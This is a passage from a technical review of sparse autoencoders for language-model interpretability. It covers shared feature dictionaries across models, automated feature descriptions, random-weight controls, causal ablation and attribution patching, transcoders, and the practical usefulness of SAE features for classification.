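The shared SAE also lost more information than the separate SAEs. Splicing it into the models raised the loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for separate SAEs. Kim and colleagues report that it keeps 94 to 99% of the separate SAEs' benefit, but their baseline replaces the whole residual stream with zeros, which raises the loss by 4.5 to 8.7, so the shared SAE's smaller increases barely lower its score. Passing activations through the dense space without the SAE changed the loss by at most 0.04, so most of the increase comes from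 the sparse code.

The choice of models also limits the claim. In the linear compatibility screen against Llama-3.2-3B, four of the nine candidates identified the matching text at least 98% of the time. The other five (Phi-3.5-mini, Gemma-3-4B, Mistral-7B, Yi-1.5-6B and Apertus-8B) scored below 5% and were excluded. The results therefore show that models already related by a good linear map can share an interface, but not how often two arbitrary models can.

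The choice of cutoff is unimportant because the gap between the scores is large, and using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference selected the same models. The ten further models that Kim and colleagues attached add little evidence that the claim holds more broadly, because they came from the same four developers' model families as the original group.

Failing the linear screen may not rule out a shared dictionary. Gemma-3-4B failed the screen, but the four-model dictionary worked for the smaller Gemma-3-1B. The experiments differed in layer, training method and model size, so the reason for the different outcomes is unclear. Applying the four-model method to the candidates that failed the screen would be useful.

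### Shared dictionaries for MLP outputs

No published result appears to show any of these methods working across models on MLP outputs. The language-model results come from the residual stream, and the original USAE and SPARC experiments used features from vision and text encoders.

As with stitching, researchers would have to choose which MLP layers to pair. If model A adds a concept in layer 10 and model B adds it in layers 12 and 13, a dictionary trained on layer 10 of A and layer 11 of B would make the concept look exclusive to A.

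A crosscoder could cover several MLP outputs in each model. With one decoder for each model $m$ and layer $\ell$, the reconstruction would be

$$\hat{x}_{m,\ell} = W^{m,\ell}_{dec}\,f + b_{m,\ell}.$$

A single feature could then write to layer 10 in A and to layers 12 and 13 in B. The training loss would need to scale each layer's error so that the layers with the largest outputs don't dominate. BatchTopK would be a sensible sparsity method, because an L1 penalty could split the concept into separate features for A and B. Gemma 2 2B and 9B would again be convenient test models, but the joint dictionary would need training from scratch, so their public SAEs could serve only as baselines.

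## Which concepts do the features stand for?

Reading a code requires knowing what each of its features responds to. A dictionary of 32,768 features is too large to label by hand, so researchers usually have a language model write a short description of each feature and then test whether the description predicts when the feature activates.

### From examples to a description

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses a typical procedure:

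1. Run the model on 2 million tokens of text, in sequences of 128, and record when each feature activates.
2. Collect the sequences in which the feature activates most strongly, and draw some others with probability proportional to its activation.
3. Mark the activating tokens in these sequences and have a language model describe what the feature responds to.
4. Give the description to a judge, also a language model, along with 14 unmarked sequences. Two contain the feature's highest activations, two come from the proportional draw, and ten are random. The judge predicts which of them activate the feature.

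The score is the accuracy of these predictions, so it is easy to overrate. If none of the ten random sequences activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" is right 10 times out of 14 and scores 71%. A score of 80% means only about one more correct answer.

The procedure is cheap enough to use on whole dictionaries. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost 1,300 dollars with Llama 3.1 or 8,500 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 200,000 dollars for earlier methods. It also found that descriptions written by language models were similar to those written by people.

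### What the strongest examples leave out

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 tokens in the sample. Its activation is 10 on the 100 tokens that are the word "violin" and 1 on the other 900, which name other instruments. The strongest examples all contain "violin", so a model shown only these will describe the feature as a detector for that word, which is wrong for 90% of the tokens that activate the feature.

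The proportional draw in step 2 is a partial remedy. The weak activations add up to 900 out of a total of 1,900, so nearly half of the sequences drawn this way would contain the name of another instrument, and the model's description might reflect that. But a description that left out the other instruments would still score well. Given the description "violin", a careful judge would be right about the ten random sequences, the two strongest and, on average, one of the two from the proportional draw, for a score of about 93%.

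Features from two models could get the same description because both activate strongly on "violin", even if one also activates weakly on other instruments and the other on words for wood. A researcher can check for this by reading examples from several ranges of activation strength.

### Features from one MLP dictionary

Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, published descriptions of features from an SAE on layer 27 of SmolLM2, a small open model. They write only that the SAE was trained on the model's "MLPs". It has 36,864 features, 64 times the 576 coordinates of an MLP output in the 135-million-parameter version, so it probably reconstructs MLP outputs rather than hidden neurons. GPT-5 mini wrote each feature's description from the 16 contexts that activated it most strongly in a set of 1.7 million sentences.

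Three of these features range from simple to more abstract:

- **Feature 18379** responds to words for actions in software instructions, above all "click". It is close to a detector for a single token.
- **Feature 3522** responds to the names of keyboard keys, such as Ctrl, Alt, Shift and Delete. The tokens differ, but they belong to one category.
- **Feature 18121** responds to code for web pages written with the React library. Its tokens include component names such as "Header" and "SearchBar" and the arrow that introduces a function. They have little in common except the kind of program they appear in.

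Paulo and Belrose found a feature for country abbreviations in Supreme Court citations at an MLP output of Pythia-160M. This feature also seems to depend on context, since the same abbreviations appear in many other kinds of text.

Other descriptions are less convincing. The one for feature 11714 lists file extensions, programming keywords, initials and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". Either the feature mixes several concepts or the description misses what these items have in common. The description of feature 9529 mentions tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". The prompt marked the activating tokens with double angle brackets, so GPT-5 mini almost certainly mistook the marking for part of the text. Marcílio-Jr and Eler used the descriptions to build a searchable map of the dictionary and did not test them against new activations, so all of them are provisional.

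A single layer near the end of a model can't show how the mix of features changes with depth. The best evidence on that comes from the residual stream. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t,$$

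where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature that activates on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has an entropy of $\ln 8$, about 2.1. In trained Pythia models, the average entropy rose from layer to layer, so features became less tied to particular words.

MLP outputs need not follow the same curve. In Pythia's first layer, they cannot reflect context at all. In later layers, they leave out the token's initial vector, which the residual stream still carries, so single-token features might become rare sooner in MLP outputs. But Lieberum and colleagues suggest that MLPs do much local processing, which could keep these features common for longer. Measuring the entropy for the Gemma Scope dictionaries would settle this for Gemma 2.

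### A control with untrained models

A description can predict a feature's activations well even if the model has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues showed this by training SAEs on models with random weights. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares five versions of each Pythia model:

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
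| Randomised, keeping embeddings | trained | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Fully randomised | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Noise control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs were TopK autoencoders trained on the residual stream over 100 million tokens, with an expansion factor of 64 and $k = 32$. Llama-3.1-70B wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE and then judged them in a test called fuzzing. In this test, each text has either the activating tokens or the wrong tokens marked, and the judge uses the description to tell which texts are marked correctly. The score is the probability that the judge ranks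 a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

At 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained model and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that description scores separated trained from random weights in a one-layer model.

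The scores also varied little with the quality of the SAE. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with an expansion factor of only 2 and $k = 4$ reconstructed activations much worse than the standard ones, but their descriptions scored about as well.

Random weights can preserve much of the structure in the text. If an activation is a sparse mixture of features, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which changes the feature directions but keeps the same code $z$. Each token starts with its own embedding, so an SAE on a random model can still learn a feature for each common token. The noise control removes this link between tokens and embeddings, and the descriptions of its features fail.

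Heap and colleagues print examples for nine features sampled from versions of Pythia-6.9B with random weights, and each feature activates most strongly on a single token. One responds to "trainers" in texts about tennis coaching, running shoes and medical simulators. Its description mentions people who train others, units of measurement and abbreviations for technologies. Another responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and its description is about people or entities with authority over something. These features respond to spellings, so someone who read only the descriptions would wrongly conclude that an untrained network represents concepts.

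An interpretability researcher replied in an online discussion that single-token features are the easiest to describe, which would explain the similar scores, and that SAEs on trained models also find other kinds, such as features for a token's position. Heap and colleagues' data partly supports this. In random models, features that activated on a wider variety of tokens had worse descriptions, but some features of the trained model activated on many tokens and still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues claim only that average description scores don't show SAEs finding more in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing more there.

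*SAEBench* ran a similar comparison on layer 10 of Pythia-1B, with SAEs of about 16,000 features. The trained model's feature descriptions scored only slightly better than the random model's. The difference was much clearer in sparse probing, which tests whether one or a few features can identify a labelled concept, such as a person's profession or the language of a text. Classifiers that read the whole residual stream reached 94% accuracy on the trained model and 84% on the random one. Accuracy was high even on the random model because the words in a text are often enough to identify its topic or language, so probing also needs a random baseline.

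This control is needed even when reconstruction is good. In tests on synthetic data with known features, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features.

In one of their smaller experiments, Heap and colleagues generated synthetic activations from either sparse features or Gaussian noise. They passed these through a randomly initialised two-layer MLP and trained SAEs on both the inputs and the outputs. For the same explained variance, inputs built from sparse features needed much less activity in the code than Gaussian noise did. This difference nearly disappeared at the output because the random MLP had made the noise easier to reconstruct sparsely. A sparse and accurate code for an MLP output may therefore result partly from the layer's architecture, regardless of what the layer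 has learned.

The control also affects how to interpret matches between models. Two untrained models with the same tokeniser would probably each have a feature for "trainers", with closely correlated activations and similar descriptions. The best matches that Wang and colleagues found between Pythia and Mamba were mostly single-token features like this. To show that two trained models have learned the same concept, a researcher needs to find matched features that activate on varied tokens and measure how many such matches two random models produce.

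### The text behind the dictionary

An SAE learns features only for what occurs in its training text. If that text contains no Korean, the SAE won't have a feature for Korean grammar, even if the model represents it well. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) proposed having the model generate the training text so that nobody has to choose it. They gave each model only the beginning-of-text token, had it generate about 100 million tokens, and trained TopK SAEs on its hidden states for that text. They then compared these SAEs with ones trained on other text collections.

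For each model and text, they trained two SAEs with different seeds and counted the features that had a counterpart in the other SAE, meaning one with a decoder cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For two Pythia models, they used collections of instructions and answers as unfamiliar text, since these models had not been trained to follow instructions.

| Training text for the SAEs | Pythia-1.4B, shared between seeds | Pythia-2.8B, shared between seeds |
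|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71% | 29% |
| Alpaca | 71% | 22% |
| Open-Instruct | 71% | 22% |
| FLAN | 61% | 13% |

Unfamiliar text can evidently make a dictionary less reproducible, but for the smaller model only FLAN made a difference. In most cases, SAEs trained on web text were at least as reproducible as those trained on text the model generated. On Llama-3.2-3B, two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 22% of their features when trained on either of two web collections, and 18% when trained on the generated text. On GPT-2, all three figures were between 52% and 54%. Cho and colleagues suspect that the generated text was not varied enough, because its opening tokens covered only a small part of the vocabulary. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so differences of one or two points mean little.

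They also counted "fake features", defined as those that activate on more than 10% of samples of random tokens. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. However, this measure would miss the problem that the random-weight control exposed, because a feature for the token "trainers" activates on random text only when that token appears. In a more practical test, they trained classifiers on each SAE's reconstructed activations. The classifiers did better with SAEs trained on the model's own text in 12 of 18 comparisons.

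Both SAEs in each pair were trained on the same text, so these results don't show how many features would remain if the text changed. That number matters more to anyone comparing two published dictionaries. If one model's SAE was trained on web pages and the other's on code, some of the features in only one dictionary will reflect differences between the texts, not the models.

The scores also depend on the test text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes single weights instead of SAE features, and measures how much of the variation in scores between weights persists when the test text changes. In models trained to have mostly zero weights, 85 to 90% of the variation persisted, compared with barely half in an ordinary pretrained model, where many weights had passed the test only because of a lucky sample. These proportions may not hold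 for SAE features, but scoring each description on several separate samples would be an easy precaution.

### Shared features or shared geometry?

Even reliable descriptions of features don't establish whether models share individual features or only a structure that different SAEs divide differently. Two papers from 2026 give different accounts.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, argue that models share a list of attributes. In their account, model $m$ represents an input $x$ as

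$$r_m(x) = A_m\big(z(x) \odot s_m(x)\big) + \text{noise}.$$

The list $z(x)$ has a 1 for each attribute the input has and a 0 for each attribute it lacks, and it is the same for all models. Each model $m$ has its own strengths $s_m(x)$, which multiply $z(x)$ entry by entry, and its own attribute directions in $A_m$. If the directions within each model are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two representations depends mostly on how many attributes the inputs share. Two models should then agree on which inputs are most alike, even if their directions have nothing in common.

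They tested this on 30 representations of captioned photographs from text models, image models, models that combine the two, and language models. For the language models, they averaged the residual stream of the middle layer over all tokens. They trained a TopK SAE with 16,384 features on each representation. For each of 1,000 inputs, they found the ten nearest neighbours in two models and counted how many were the same. Chance would give an overlap of about 1%.

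The overlap was typically higher for the sparse codes than for the dense representations, especially between text and image models. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models that handle the same kind of data. Some of the gain may not come from sparsity, because subtracting the mean from the dense representations also increased the overlap for every pair of models, and an SAE's bias can do the same. Before comparing the codes, Bangachev and colleagues also removed features that activated on more than 10% of inputs or on fewer than one in 100,000.

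In a separate test on single words, language models and text-embedding models had more similar representations of common words than of rare ones. Two models' features for rare concepts may therefore match poorly because each model was trained on too few examples to represent those concepts precisely.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) question whether single directions are the right unit for describing concepts in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They studied concepts that vary continuously or in a cycle, such as years, temperatures, colours and days of the week. In the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, the activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which they call a manifold. They trained five types of SAE at that layer, with expansion factors of 8 and 16, and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance.

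None of the SAE types represented these concepts compactly. Each feature typically covered one stretch of a curve and overlapped with its neighbours, so reconstructing a concept took many more features than the curve has dimensions. For the concept of calendar years, most SAEs had some features that activated on years with the same last digit and others that represented the decade. A description such as "years ending in 7" could be accurate for one of these features without showing that the feature is part of a representation of time.

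Two dictionaries could look different even when their features represent the same concept. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle. One SAE has three features for it, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has three at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either dictionary can build every point on the circle from at most two of its directions. But the highest cosine similarity between a feature of one and a feature of the other is $\cos 60^\circ = 0.5$, so matching with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matching features.

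Bangachev and colleagues' neighbour test would instead find high overlap between the same two dictionaries, because times that are close together have similar codes in both. The two papers' findings are therefore compatible, since Bangachev and colleagues compare which inputs are alike, while the other paper examines how features divide a concept.

If models share a list of separate attributes, well-trained SAEs should find features that match one to one. If models instead share curves, one-to-one matches may fail even when the models agree perfectly. Bangachev and colleagues matched features one to one and found a correlation thousands of standard deviations above a shuffled baseline. This rules out chance but does not show that most features have a close match.

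Bhalla and colleagues offer this as a reason why SAEs with different seeds learn different features. They show in plots that different types of SAE divide the space around the days of the week differently, but they did not measure whether groups of features from separate runs trace the same curve. The closest evidence comes from Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the unstable features of separate GPT-2 SAEs occupy largely the same part of the activation space. That result does not cover MLP outputs, and neither of the 2026 papers tested them.

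In one method, Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to activate together or separately, after adjusting for how common each feature is. This clearly separated colours, days and temperatures, whereas the cosine similarity of decoder directions did not. Activation patterns do not depend on a model's basis, so a researcher could find such groups in two models and compare the groups instead of single features. However, Bhalla and colleagues consider the grouping unreliable because many features respond to more than one concept.

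## Do the features matter to the rest of the model's computation?

An accurate description of a feature predicts when it activates, but the feature may still have no effect on what the model does next. Suppose a researcher reports that an MLP output has a feature for plural subjects. This could be a claim about correlation (the feature tends to activate when the subject is plural), readability (a classifier given the code can tell plural subjects from singular ones), or use (later layers rely on the feature to choose "are" over "is").

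Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. If an MLP encodes whether the subject is singular or plural along a direction that has no effect on the output of any later weight matrix, a classifier can recover this information perfectly, but deleting it wouldn't affect the model's later computation. Most cross-model studies match features by activation, which tests only for correlation.

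Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, review 138 studies and grade kinds of evidence that a model uses a feature. They count features activating together as weak evidence and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence also needs controls for reconstruction error and tests of other pathways that could explain the effect.

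### Removing a feature from an MLP output

Suppose a feature in the code for an MLP output $m$ has activation $a$ and decoder direction $d$. Ablating (removing) the feature changes the output to $m - a\,d$. The layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream changes from $r + m$ to $r + m - a\,d$.

This edit leaves the SAE's error in place. A researcher could instead replace $m$ with the SAE's reconstruction minus the feature, but that removes the error too. If splicing in the full reconstruction raises the loss by 0.11 and removing the feature adds 0.01, the measured rise is 0.12, and most of it comes from removing the error.

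To predict the next token, the model normalises the final residual stream and takes its inner product with an output vector $u_v$ for each token $v$. The result is the token's score, or logit. Let $s$ be the number by which the normalisation divides the stream, treated here as fixed. If no later layer responded to the removal, the score of $v$ would change by

$$-\frac{a\,(u_v \cdot d)}{s}.$$

This is the feature's direct effect. Let $a = 3$, $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $s = 2$, with output vectors $(2, 1)$ for "are" and $(0, 1)$ for "is". Removing the feature lowers the score of "are" by 3.0 and the score of "is" by 1.2, so the advantage of "are" shrinks by 1.8. Odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "are" would fall to 0.66 to 1, because $e^{-1.8}$ is about 0.165.

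But removing the feature also changes what later layers compute. Suppose a neuron in a later MLP has input weights $(1, 0)$ and a pre-activation of 1.0, and each unit of its activation reduces the advantage of "are" by 1.5. Ignoring normalisation at that layer, removing the feature lowers the pre-activation by $3 \times 0.6 = 1.8$, which switches the neuron off. This raises the advantage of "are" by 1.5, so the total effect is $-0.3$ instead of $-1.8$. In a real model, the change passes through thousands of neurons, and attention can carry it to later tokens. The only exact way to find the total effect is to run the rest of the model with the feature removed.

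### Estimating effects with gradients

A separate run for every feature is too slow when each layer has tens of thousands of them. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together, by multiplying a gradient by the change in activation:

$$\text{effect of feature } i \approx \frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}\,(f_i^{new} - f_i).$$

Here $y$ is the quantity of interest, such as the advantage of "are" over "is". The new activation is either zero, which ablates the feature, or the feature's activation on a contrasting sentence.

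In the example, the gradient is 0.6 along the direct path and $-0.9$ through the neuron, or $-0.3$ in total. Multiplying by the change of $-3$ gives an estimate of $+0.9$, which has the wrong sign because the calculation lets the neuron's activation fall below zero, even though it can't be negative.

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) reduce this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* by averaging the gradient at ten points between the new activation and the old one. The neuron is active at five of them, so the average gradient is 0.15 and the estimate is $-0.45$, much closer to the true $-0.3$. In real models, they found that a single gradient was accurate for most features but gave estimates that were too small in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream.

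### Adding a direction

Researchers can also add a feature's direction to the residual stream where the feature is inactive, and check whether the model behaves as if the concept were present. This helps when ablation has little effect because another pathway supplies the same information. However, the added vector can push the model into states it never reaches on its own.

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which a successful intervention identifies the wrong mechanism. In a simplified version, let $p$ and $q$ be perpendicular unit vectors. The activation is $2p$ on plural sentences and $-2p$ on singular ones, but no later layer responds to $p$. Later layers would respond strongly to $q$, but the activation never has a component along $q$.

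Now a researcher tests the direction $v = (p + q)/\sqrt{2}$ by replacing a plural sentence's component along $v$ with that of a singular sentence. The component changes from $\sqrt{2}$ to $-\sqrt{2}$, so the edit adds $-2\sqrt{2}\,v = -2p - 2q$, and the activation becomes $-2q$. The model's answer changes, although the model never uses $q$ on ordinary text.

Training an SAE to reconstruct activations partly protects against this. Real activations have no component along $q$, so any decoder direction with such a component would add reconstruction error. Directions trained only for their effect on the model's output lack this protection.

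### The features behind a behaviour

Marks and colleagues used gradient estimates to find what they call sparse feature circuits, small sets of features that account for a particular behaviour. For Pythia-70M, they trained ReLU SAEs with 32,768 features on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 features, which were trained at slightly different sites. Gemma Scope's MLP SAEs reconstruct the MLP output after normalisation, and its attention SAEs reconstruct the input to the attention layer's final matrix rather than the layer's output.

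They treat each feature at each token as a node in the model's computation. They also treat each SAE's reconstruction error as a node, so the nodes add up to the original activation and the model behaves normally until someone changes a node.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should choose "does", although the nearest noun is plural. They paired such sentences with versions in which only the subject's number differed, estimated the effect of swapping each node's value, and kept the nodes with the largest effects. To test a circuit $C$, they replaced every node outside it with its average value and measured the faithfulness

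$$\frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. If the advantage of the correct verb is 3.0 in the full model, 0.2 with every node averaged and 1.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $1.4/2.8 = 0.5$.

Circuits built from features needed about 100 nodes to account for most of Pythia's performance on the task, and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' ability to do the task, while hundreds of neurons had to be removed in Pythia and thousands in Gemma to do the same.

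This is good evidence that the models use these features, with two qualifications. Marks and colleagues scored only the last two thirds of each circuit, because the early nodes mostly respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words. The error nodes also give the feature circuits an advantage, because each error node is a whole vector, which can contain anything the SAE missed.

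Removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely reduced performance, while removing those of the MLP and attention SAEs did less damage. This is encouraging for MLP outputs, but information missing from one layer's code can still reach later layers through the residual stream.

Marks and colleagues' comparison with neurons is also limited, because they use "neuron" for any single coordinate of the vectors they study, including the coordinates of an MLP output. Their result therefore does not establish that circuits built from the hidden neurons inside an MLP would need to be large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) makes the opposing case in its title. If it is right, an SAE may not be necessary for finding a small circuit within one model. Comparing two models would still be a problem, because their neurons have no common numbering.

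### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people can use feature descriptions to predict what an ablation will do. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. In the training data every professor was male and every nurse female, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

They then found the features that mattered most to each classifier, 67 for Pythia-70M and 46 for Gemma 2 2B. A person judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted words associated with women. The researchers set those features to zero and tested the classifiers on balanced data, where gender gives no information about profession. In the table, a gender accuracy of 50% means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender.

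| Classifier | Pythia, profession | Pythia, gender | Gemma, profession | Gemma, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

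Retraining on the original, biased data gave results as good as training on balanced data. The random control shows that the choice of features mattered. The researchers could not interpret the neurons with the largest effects well enough to judge which to remove. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons in Pythia, profession accuracy reached only 75.5%.

A simpler method came close for Gemma. It trains the classifier on an input's similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and reached 90.2% for profession and 50.1% for gender. It did worse on Pythia and requires knowing the relevant concepts in advance.

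The classifier is a linear layer added on top of the language model's residual stream, so the experiment shows that this layer depends on the features, but not that the model uses them to predict text. Because the features came from all three sites, the result also doesn't isolate the contribution of MLP outputs.

### What the SAE's error contains

In the 2024 preprint of the same work, Marks and colleagues report that the error accounts for 1 to 15% of the activations' variance. The error is a different vector for every token, so no single description fits it. The training method suggests that it includes concepts for which the dictionary has no feature, and weak activations that a threshold or a TopK step set to zero.

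The L1 penalty used to train the Pythia SAEs adds another component to the error. In the earlier shrinkage example, a concept had a true strength of 2, but the SAE gave its feature an activation of 1.8. The missing 0.2 is part of the error and points in the feature's direction. Ablating the feature while keeping the error therefore leaves a tenth of the concept in the model, so the measured effect is too small.

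Transferring a representation from one model to another through an autoencoder's code leaves out the autoencoder's reconstruction error. Error nodes with a large effect in a circuit are therefore a sign that the transfer will lose something the first model uses in its computation.

### Training on the model's output instead

Like explained variance, reconstruction loss doesn't measure how later layers use each direction. Suppose two perpendicular features are equally common. The first has an activation of 10 and no effect on later computation, while the second has an activation of 1 and determines the next word. If an SAE can learn only one of them, learning the first reduces squared error by 100 on each token where it is active, and learning the second reduces it by 1.

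Among the MLP-output SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained on Pythia, explaining more variance did not always mean a smaller increase in loss. The third-layer SAE explained 99% of the variance but raised the loss by 0.11 when its reconstruction replaced the MLP output, while the second-layer SAE explained only 85% and raised the loss by 0.06. The two layers do different work, so the comparison is only suggestive.

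Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the loss. They splice the SAE's output into the model during training and let the frozen model run on. The SAE learns to keep the model's predictions $\hat{y}$ close to the original predictions $y$:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

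Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions. Nothing in this loss rewards the SAE for reconstructing its input.

An SAE can satisfy this loss by sending the model down an unusual path, as in the example with $q$. To discourage this, a second version adds the squared differences between the original and altered activations at all later layers. Braun and colleagues compared both versions with an ordinary SAE on the residual stream of GPT-2 small before its seventh layer, starting with 46,080 features each. They chose three SAEs that caused similar increases in loss:

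| What the SAE learns to match | Active features per token | Live features | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own input | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The model's predictions | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions needed far fewer active features than the ordinary SAE. At an equal number of active features, they raised the loss less than 45% as much. End-to-end training takes 2 to 3.5 times as long to run, but the extra computation doesn't explain the gap, because giving the ordinary SAE a wider dictionary or twice the training data made no noticeable difference. Many of the ordinary SAE's features evidently describe patterns in the text that matter little to GPT-2's predictions.

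Comparing models also requires features that recur between training runs. SAEs trained only to match the model's predictions learned quite different features when the seed changed, and they altered later activations much more than the ordinary SAE did. SAEs trained to match later activations as well had neither problem, so they are the better choice for comparisons. Automatic descriptions of their features were at least as accurate as those for the ordinary SAE.

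Braun and colleagues did not test MLP outputs. At an MLP output, the loss on predictions would be a weaker signal, for the same reason that a small splicing loss is weak evidence there. Matching later activations would probably matter more than it did for GPT-2's residual stream.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the form of an SAE, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input $u$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,u + b_{enc}), \qquad L = \lVert m - (W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1.$$

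An SAE on $m$ describes the MLP's output, whereas a transcoder also gives a possible account of how the MLP computed it. Each transcoder feature detects a direction in the MLP's input and writes a direction in its output, so a transcoder can replace the whole MLP.

This makes some links between layers easy to calculate. If an earlier transcoder feature has activation $f_i$ and decoder direction $d_i$, its direct contribution to a later feature's pre-activation is $f_i\,(w_j \cdot d_i)$, up to the normalisation. With $f_i = 3$, $d_i = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $w_j = (1, -0.5)$, the inner product is 0.2 and the contribution is 0.6. The inner product is the same for every text, so researchers can read such links from the weights. A nonlinear MLP lies between the features of two MLP-output SAEs, so the same link would depend on everything else in that MLP's input.

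Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) argue in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* that transcoder features are also easier to interpret than sparse autoencoder features.

Transcoders do not solve the problem that Braun and colleagues address. The loss still measures error in $m$, so it can favour output directions that later layers ignore. With the two equally common features above, capturing the useless one would reduce the transcoder's error by 100 and capturing the useful one would reduce it by 1, as with the SAE. A transcoder may also imitate the MLP's output using a computation different from the MLP's, so its features need causal tests as well.

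### Do SAE features help with practical tasks?

If SAE features describe well what a model represents, they should help detect concepts or change the model's behaviour. The SAE's code is computed from the activation, so a classifier trained on the code cannot have more information than one trained on the activation. Any advantage must come from the code having a more convenient form, which might help when there is little training data.

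Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, found such an advantage. They used Gemma Scope's residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, 9B and the instruction-tuned 9B-IT, and tried to detect toxic text, harmful prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For each text, they summed each feature's activations over all tokens and replaced the sum with 1 if it exceeded 1 and with 0 otherwise. They then trained a logistic regression on these binary values.

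On toxic text in several languages, the SAE classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a classifier on the model's hidden state. (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected.) Some of this advantage may come from pooling, because the SAE classifier received information from every token, while the hidden-state classifier received only the last token's activation.

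Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a stricter comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested SAE classifiers against simple baselines when data was scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled or different from the training data, and found no consistent advantage. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the apparent advantage of pooled SAE classifiers shrank when the comparison included baselines that pooled the ordinary activations over tokens. They caution that the two studies differ in data and method, so pooling may not explain all of the disagreement.

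Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released Gemma Scope, reported negative results for SAEs in March 2025. Linear classifiers trained on ordinary activations detected harmful intent in users' prompts almost perfectly, even in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Classifiers built on a few SAE features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The team decided to make SAE research a lower priority.

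*SAEBench* also reports that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably lead to better results on practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed slightly worse than other designs but separated concepts better. One of the benchmark's tests automates the experiment with professors and nurses, so it tests causal effects, not just what a classifier can read.

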